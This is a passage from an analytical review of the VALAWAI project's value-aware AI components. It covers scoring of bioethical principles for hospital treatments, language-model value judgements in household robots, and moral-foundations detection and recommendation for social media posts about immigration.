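*f* = (1 − 0) + (0.5 − 1) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The positive score means that the relief outweighs the added frailty. The formula gives a full step in discomfort exactly the same weight as a full step in frailty, which is an unstated ethical judgement. With more criteria the sum could go above 1, so *G* would have to scale it to fit the interface's range.

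The same calculation gives 0.5 for beneficence and 0.5 for non-maleficence. The two scores can differ only if the values have different criteria or functions, and the team has published one list of criteria for both. Equal scores conflict with the doctors' judgment on Case #4 that the catheter promoted beneficence and demoted non-maleficence.

One way to separate the values is to count only improvements towards beneficence and only deteriorations towards non-maleficence. The invented patient would then score 1 for beneficence and −0.5 for non-maleficence, and the doctor would see a conflict that isn't visible in the single score of 0.5. This also matches the team's description of beneficence as measuring good and non-maleficence as measuring harm.

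### Scoring autonomy and justice

For autonomy, the doctors and researchers agreed on three norms. Staff must inform the patient of what receiving and not receiving a treatment would involve, unless the patient prefers not to know. They must respect the patient's wishes about treatment. And they must not coerce or persuade the patient to accept or refuse it. The medical team reports whether it has satisfied each norm, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, because a program would otherwise have to interpret consent forms and bedside conversations. The suggested score is a weighted sum:

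*f*(autonomy) = *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + *w*₃*n*₃

If each weight is one third, the score is 0.67 when staff fully inform a patient and follow the patient's wishes but press the patient into agreeing. This fits poorly with the team's definition of a duty-based value as one that some actions violate under any circumstances, because in a weighted sum, good conduct on two norms makes up for a breach of the third. Taking the lowest of the three numbers instead of the sum would avoid this. The scale also needs work, because with positive weights the score cannot fall below 0. Even a plan that breaks all three norms would look neutral in the interface, where 0 means neither promoted nor demoted.

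A more serious gap is that none of the variables *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ records whether the doctors did what the patient wanted. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say these variables correspond to the three norms, but describe them as whether the patient understands the instructions, has been informed about each treatment, and decided without pressure. A separate criterion records whether the patient has left instructions about treatment, but not whether anyone followed them. Under this description, a doctor could fully inform a patient, hear a free and clear refusal, treat the patient anyway and still get the highest score for autonomy.

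Neither of the team's 2024 papers contains agreed norms for justice. One difficulty is that justice concerns other people as well as the patient. Judging whether a treatment is just requires knowing, among other things, how the hospital treated similar patients, which a single treatment plan does not include.

### What the valuators calculate

The toolbox nevertheless includes a valuator for justice, which returns a score like the other three. VALAWAI says in its catalogue that each valuator "calculates" its value for a treatment but gives no formula, so the catalogue doesn't show whether the published components follow the definitions in the papers.

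The doctor enters the patient's status before the treatment and the expected status after it. The formula for beneficence and non-maleficence requires these inputs, so the valuators may use it. If they do, their scores depend on the doctor's own forecast, and an optimistic doctor will get a more favourable ethical assessment. The match between inputs and formulas is doubtful for autonomy and justice, because the walkthrough has no step in which the doctor reports whether the patient was informed or pressured. It also has no step that takes other patients into account, so a doctor could not tell what a justice score of 0.4 meant.

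### Asking the clinicians

The team first tried to settle the definitions through discussions with three doctors from Hospital del Mar, held over several months in 2023 and 2024. The doctors are also co-authors of the papers. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write in their introduction that this produced clear equations for beneficence and non-maleficence. But later they present only the general form and a list of criteria, and explain that specifying the functions proved too slow and would have reflected the views of very few people.

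They therefore designed a study that asks clinicians to judge concrete cases and then searches for a formula that reproduces their answers. It starts from 75 real cases. Five medical professionals review 15 each, pick out those in which values may conflict, and name the criteria responsible. The researchers then vary these criteria to create about 150 realistic synthetic cases. Ten doctors and nurses from various departments take part in two phases:

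1. Each participant receives 15 cases, with the diagnosis and a proposed action, and predicts how the patient's condition will change. One person assesses each case.
2. Each participant receives 45 different cases, now with the predicted outcome and the information about autonomy but without the diagnosis. They mark each of the four principles as promoted, demoted or not affected, or answer "don't know". Three people assess each case.

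The researchers do not show participants the diagnosis because they and the doctors expect it to be irrelevant given the patient's general condition. They hope that including many different diagnoses will help check this, but it is hard to see how, since participants cannot respond to a diagnosis they never see. A better test would show the diagnosis to half of the participants and compare the two groups' answers.

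An evolutionary algorithm then searches for the formula. It builds candidates from the criteria, whole numbers and the four arithmetic operations, and looks for the one that maximises

Aff(*f*) − λ × Comp(*f*)

Here Aff is how well the formula *f* fits the answers, Comp is the number of operations in it, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. The penalty is important because a long formula could fit the answers by chance when there are 13 criteria, each measured before and after the action, and only 150 cases. The researchers do not describe a test on cases kept out of the search.

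The published method also contains two apparent slips. It allows a candidate formula to include the clinician's own answer, so the best formula would simply be that answer. It also suggests mean absolute error as the measure of fit, but a larger error means a worse fit, so the search would have to minimise it. Both are easy to correct in code. A harder limitation is that the four operations cannot directly count only improvements or only deteriorations, which is the natural way to tell beneficence from non-maleficence. Operators such as maximum and minimum would make this possible, but the researchers leave them to future work.

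For justice, the team has nothing to search over yet. It hopes the clinicians' comments on the real cases will reveal suitable norms, which a later study could turn into a formula.

The study's results have not appeared in the project's public record. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write in their conclusion that they "conducted a user study", but report no answers or fitted formulas. Osman, in a chapter published in 2025, still calls the study ongoing. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which runs to March 2025, describes the medical work as advancing the design of tools, with assessment still to come. As of December 2025, CORDIS's list of the project's publications included the study's design but not its findings.

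Meanwhile, the team has planned how to use the answers. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that learns from clinicians' judgements to predict how well each possible action will serve each principle for a given patient. The algorithm then discards any action if another serves at least one principle better and none worse. The remaining actions form the Pareto front.

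Suppose action A scores 0.6 for beneficence and −0.2 for non-maleficence, B scores 0.3 and 0.1, and C scores 0.2 and −0.3. The algorithm drops C because it scores lower than A on both principles. It keeps A and B and lets the user choose between them, since that choice depends on how much harm a benefit is worth. This is consistent with the team's view that the principles have no fixed order.

The last step, building a protocol, is less consistent with it. The algorithm makes the chosen action obligatory for every patient in the same state. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that the resulting protocol will be "value-aligned to all bioethical values" by construction, but if the user picks A, the protocol requires an action that demotes non-maleficence. The protocol also fixes in advance a choice that the NIT scale was meant to give to patients and doctors together. The team has not yet tried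 the algorithm on Hospital del Mar's protocols.

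## Conversational robots and social media

A household robot has to act without a person checking each step, unlike the hospital application, where a doctor reads the value scores and makes the decision. In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme describe a robot that cleans when the time seems most convenient. It might need to behave differently when guests are present, when the family is spending time together or when someone is ill. Fixed rules cannot cover every situation, and people disagree about how to behave in many of them. For example, a host who tells guests they may take off their shoes will please some and embarrass others.

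Abbo and Belpaeme, of Ghent University, propose a robot based on VALAWAI's three layers and the Robot Operating System (ROS), which VALAWAI also presents as an alternative to its own message router. In C2, a large language model would supply "common ground", the background knowledge that people in a conversation take for granted, and use it to work out which values a situation involves. People cannot verify how such models reason, so the researchers are also considering a formal model of values. The toolbox contains a simpler system that only handles conversation.

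| Layer | Published in the toolbox | Planned for the ROS robot |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Speech interface for the Furhat robot, text interface | Sensors and actuators, partly from existing ROS packages |
| C1 | Language-model dialogue manager | Integration and control, partly from existing ROS packages |
| C2 | Language-model reflection on a fixed list of values | Detection of users' preferences in real time, reasoning about values |

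### From a spoken sentence to a reflection

Furhat is a robot head with a projected face, microphones and speakers. When a guest asks it, "Can I smoke in here?", the C0 component uses the robot's built-in speech recognition to turn the question into text, according to VALAWAI's *Furhat Interface*. The component does not use the camera, face recognition or head movements, so it cannot detect a guest who stays silent. For debugging, a developer can type the question into the text interface instead.

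VALAWAI's *LLM dialogue manager* describes the C1 component, a fine-tuned language model that chooses the reply based on the latest message, the conversation so far and reflections from C2. VALAWAI's *LLM Reflection* defines a reflection as a short text used to control other components. C2 writes it after comparing the dialogue with a list of values, which might include "do not smoke in the house". The reflection could be that a guest should smoke outside, and the robot could then politely say so through its speaker, using the dialogue manager's reply.

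Here, unlike in the hospital demonstration, the output of a C2 component feeds into a C1 decision. But the language model receives the reflection only as additional text, and nothing guarantees that its reply will follow it. The documentation also does not specify whether the dialogue manager waits for the reflection. If the manager doesn't wait, the guest may get permission to smoke before the correction arrives. VALAWAI acknowledges that the effect of steering the system by text still needs study. Running the same conversations with and without reflections, and with conflicting lists of values, could test this effect.

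VALAWAI justifies writing values as text partly by arguing that household values are often rules, and that mistakes at home matter less than mistakes by a self-driving car. A language model can also apply text to a wide range of unstructured situations. In the architecture's terms, however, "do not smoke in the house" is a norm, and norms belong to C1. The difference between a norm and a value matters when a guest asks about an e-cigarette or a scented candle, because the rule doesn't include the family's reason for it. The reason could be a child's asthma or a dislike of the smell, so the language model has to guess.

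The list is also fixed once the component is configured. VALAWAI does not yet support values that change over time or depend on the speaker, which it leaves to future work. The published component therefore has no special way to handle guests unless someone writes the exceptions into the list, even though guests are the case that motivates the design.

### Which values matter to people

To learn what people wanted, the Ghent researchers began with a focus group of 15- to 29-year-olds who had no experience of robots. The participants saw domestic robots mainly as tools for chores, not as companions, and worried most about safety and privacy.

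In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025), Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale then reviewed research on social robots in healthcare, education and the home. They narrowed 2,079 database records to 43 publications and extracted 235 passages, which they sorted into 24 topics under nine values. Six experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology discussed the results in two online focus groups. The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Some topics describe opposing effects. For example, a robot can keep a lonely person company, but it can also replace that person's contact with other people.

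The list gives designers a useful set of questions, and the team turned it into a web tool for them. It is a less secure basis for a household robot, because 24 of the 43 publications concern healthcare and only one is mainly about home use. All the researchers who wrote the publications worked in North America or Western Europe.

### Language models as judges of values

If a robot relies on a language model, people need to accept the model's judgements. In *Social Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Abbo, Marchesi and colleagues gave five models 20 everyday situations in a family home and asked what they would do. Each model answered three times, and three people answered the same questions. In June 2023, 222 online raters scored the answers from 1 to 10 on how much sense they made and how far the raters agreed with them, with agreement serving as an indirect measure of value alignment.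 Raters who scored a model's answers also chose between a set of its answers and a set written by a person.

| Source of the answers | Makes sense | Agreement | Raters who preferred the model to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.00 | 8.19 | 30 of 37 |
| PaLM-2 | 8.87 | 8.23 | 28 of 40 |
| GPT-3 | 8.55 | 7.93 | 22 of 30 |
| LLaMA-2 | 6.54 | 5.25 | 7 of 41 |
| BLOOM | 6.27 | 4.65 | 4 of 34 |
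| People | 8.72 | 7.67 | – |

In one situation, a guest asks about the family's finances. GPT-4 politely declined to discuss a private matter, while LLaMA-2 answered, "I slap him in his nose." The gap between the better and worse models is clear. The comparison with people is weaker because it rests on only three individuals, who often wrote very little. One of them answered the guest's question with "I would say I don't know." Raters may have preferred GPT-4's answers because they were fuller and more polite, rather than because the raters shared its values.

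Models did worse with pictures. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Vision Language Models as Values Detectors*, generated twelve images of domestic scenes and asked 14 researchers and professors to name the relevant element in each. They asked five models nearly the same question three times per image and counted how often the answer matched the most common human one. One model responded to an image of a man crying in the shower by stressing the importance of a clean bathroom. The best model, LLaVA 34B, scored 0.42 out of 1, GPT-4o scored 0.33 and the weakest scored 0.14, though the differences between models were not statistically significant.

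These scores partly reflect disagreement among the annotators. Shown a picture of a dog being sick on a carpet, only five of the 14 gave the most common answer, which was concern for the dog's health. In 16% of the mismatches, the model expressed more concern than most annotators. For instance, most annotators only mentioned a woman who had slipped in a bathroom, while most models expressed concern for her health. Newer models may well score higher, but a good test would also need a better standard than the most popular answer to a vague question.

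### From judging to acting

Neither experiment connected a model's judgement to a robot. Abbo and Belpaeme (2023), in *I Was Blind but Now I See*, had already enabled a Furhat robot to see by sending GPT-4 a camera frame every five seconds along with the conversation. To keep the input short, the system retains up to four frames and replaces older ones with a written summary. It keeps this summary separate from the dialogue, which stops image descriptions from crowding out what people have said.

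The researchers report six sessions in a laboratory and a home. The robot identified a coffee machine when a user asked for help with "this", and it advised another user to wear the jacket with a hood because it was raining. When a person lying on a bathroom floor asked for help, it recognised a problem and offered advice, but its voice was too calm for the situation. Replies took about one second in the morning and up to seven later in the day.

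The sessions show that a camera can give a conversation useful context. They do not test value awareness, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to play a friendly, curious child and gave it no values to apply. The researchers note that they have not yet rigorously verified whether people find the conversations engaging.

Among the robot studies, a simulated vacuum cleaner comes closest to showing values changing behaviour. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026) connected GPT-4o to a small wheeled robot that runs ROS 2. The robot turns on the spot and takes ten pictures. GPT-4o identifies people, pets and activities, reasons step by step about values, the time of day and the consequences of each action, and then decides whether to clean, wait or return to the charging station. While the robot cleans, the model keeps checking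 new pictures for possible value violations and can interrupt the job.

The team tested the robot in a living room under three conditions. When a person was watching television, the robot postponed cleaning because of the noise. When the person was looking at a phone and no film was playing, it started cleaning. When a dog was moving nearby, it decided not to clean because it might hurt or frighten the dog.

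These decisions are sensible, but a simple rule against vacuuming near a television or a dog would produce the same behaviour. The researchers prompted the model to respect "the homeowner's values" without stating what they are. To show that values drive the decisions, they would have to change the values and keep the room the same. For example, the robot should vacuum during the film if the homeowner cares more about cleanliness than quiet. The team made only qualitative observations and did not run this comparison. One model also handles perception, judgement and decision, so the system does not test a separate C2 layer.

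Language models sometimes endorse a value when asked about it and then recommend an action that conflicts with it, a mismatch known as the value–action gap. The robot studies provide some evidence that models can recognise what matters in a household scene, but only three anecdotes about acting on it.

### Whose values the model applies

When the prompt omits the family's values, the model relies on its training data. Abbo and colleagues write that language models mostly reflect Western, US-centric culture. Their example is that most models treat breaking spaghetti before cooking it as acceptable, which Americans find convenient but Italians frown upon. The studies above could easily miss more serious cases because most of the raters lived in English-speaking countries or South Africa, and half of the 14 annotators were Belgian.

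As remedies, the team suggests that developers fine-tune a model on a wider range of values or state the cultural context in the prompt, which seemed to help in informal trials. Users could also tell the robot their habits and preferences by voice or text. Abbo and Belpaeme plan user studies with participants from varied backgrounds.

Asking users is the most direct remedy because the robot doesn't have to guess. It works best for residents, who have time to correct the robot, and less well for a guest who visits for an hour. Stating the guest's culture in the prompt would make the robot rely on a stereotype instead. Fine-tuning can broaden what a model recognises, but somebody still has to decide which value takes priority when a guest and a host disagree, for example about shoes.

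### Moral foundations in posts about immigration

The social media application, led by researchers at Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), uses a more general account of values, moral foundations theory. This theory, associated with Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham, holds that moral judgement rests on a few innate psychological systems that all humans share. Each pairs a virtue with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, purity and degradation. Some versions, including the one in *MoralBERT* (2024), add liberty and oppression. The Ghent team considers these categories too abstract for designing robots, but they suit political argument better. In the project talk *VALAWAI* (2025), Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues point out that moral foundations correlate with political sides and with online hostility.

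An Italian post might read, in translation, "We have a duty to rescue people at sea." One C0 component cleans up the text, and another identifies the topic. VALAWAI's *Topic detection model* describes a program trained on tweets about immigration posted by political and news accounts between 2018 and 2022. The program returns a distribution over 36 topics, so a post can belong partly to sea rescue and partly to European policy, for example.

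According to VALAWAI's *MFT Values Detection*, the moral detector gives each post two labels. The first is one of the five pairs or "no moral". The second is prescriptive if the post praises a virtue, prohibitive if it condemns misconduct, or neither. The post about rescue should be labelled care/harm and prescriptive, and "Letting people drown is a disgrace" should be labelled care/harm and prohibitive.

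VALAWAI places this detector in C2. It fits better in C0, with the topic detector, under the architecture's definitions, because it classifies what people write and does not assess the system's own behaviour.

The detector is a version of the language model BERT that the researchers fine-tuned on 1,724 hand-labelled tweets. Prevedello and colleagues call the approach "very accurate" but say it works only on topics in its training data. Neither they nor VALAWAI's component page gives an accuracy figure. An alternative that looks for characteristic patterns of meaning can extend to other topics, but it misses many moral statements (low sensitivity), though it seldom flags a text that contains none (high specificity).

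The Sony CSL group used the trained detector to label a much larger collection, from Italian news sources and political organisations that accounted for about 95% of online engagement in 2018–2022. It then grouped accounts by who shared whose posts. When the group restricted the analysis to tweets with moral content, political groups that had looked alike separated more clearly. CORDIS lists this finer separation of viewpoints among the project's main results.

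The result makes moral language a useful signal for mapping a debate, but it is less clear why. Removing tweets without moral content also removes much neutral news, which people on every side may share. A comparison with tweets selected for strong emotion or open partisanship would show whether moral content adds anything beyond these. People can also appeal to the same moral foundation while holding different opinions. One person can appeal to care for migrants and another to care for poor citizens, and the detector may give both posts the same label.

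### Recommending opposing views

The group hopes to exploit that ambiguity by recommending posts from the other side of a debate that are close to the user's own moral profile. For example, a reader who cares most about loyalty might be more willing to consider a case for immigration based on loyalty to neighbours than one based on fairness.

The published C1 component does only part of this. VALAWAI's *Moral-topic similarity* gives a formula for how desirable a post is to a user. Without the artificial noise that it adds for simulations, the score is:

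*r* = λ × (moral similarity) + (1 − λ) × (topic similarity)

Each similarity compares the post with the user's preferences, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on moral similarity. If a post has a moral similarity of 0.6 and a topic similarity of 0.9, a λ of 0.2 gives a score of 0.84. VALAWAI's explanation below the formula reverses the weights, so that a larger λ favours topics and the same post scores 0.66. A developer should check which version the code uses.

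Neither version accounts for which side of the debate a post comes from. Used alone, the component would favour posts that match the user's existing preferences, which could reinforce an echo chamber. The proposed recommender would first have to select posts from the opposing side and then rank them by moral similarity. It would also have to learn the user's profile, which someone must currently enter by hand.

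By February 2025 the group had a prototype that reports on the state of public debate by combining moral values, keywords, clusters of opinion and toxicity. Prevedello and colleagues listed the recommender as future work, a plug-in that would also show users how well a post matches their morals. CORDIS also describes the recommendations in the future tense. The evidence so far therefore concerns recognising values in text. Moral values have changed a recommender's output only in the simulation described earlier, where the researchers wrote the values' influence into the formula.

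No published trial shows whether users would read the recommended posts or become less hostile after reading them. A trial should compare morally matched opposing posts with randomly chosen ones, because any benefit might come simply from seeing the other side.
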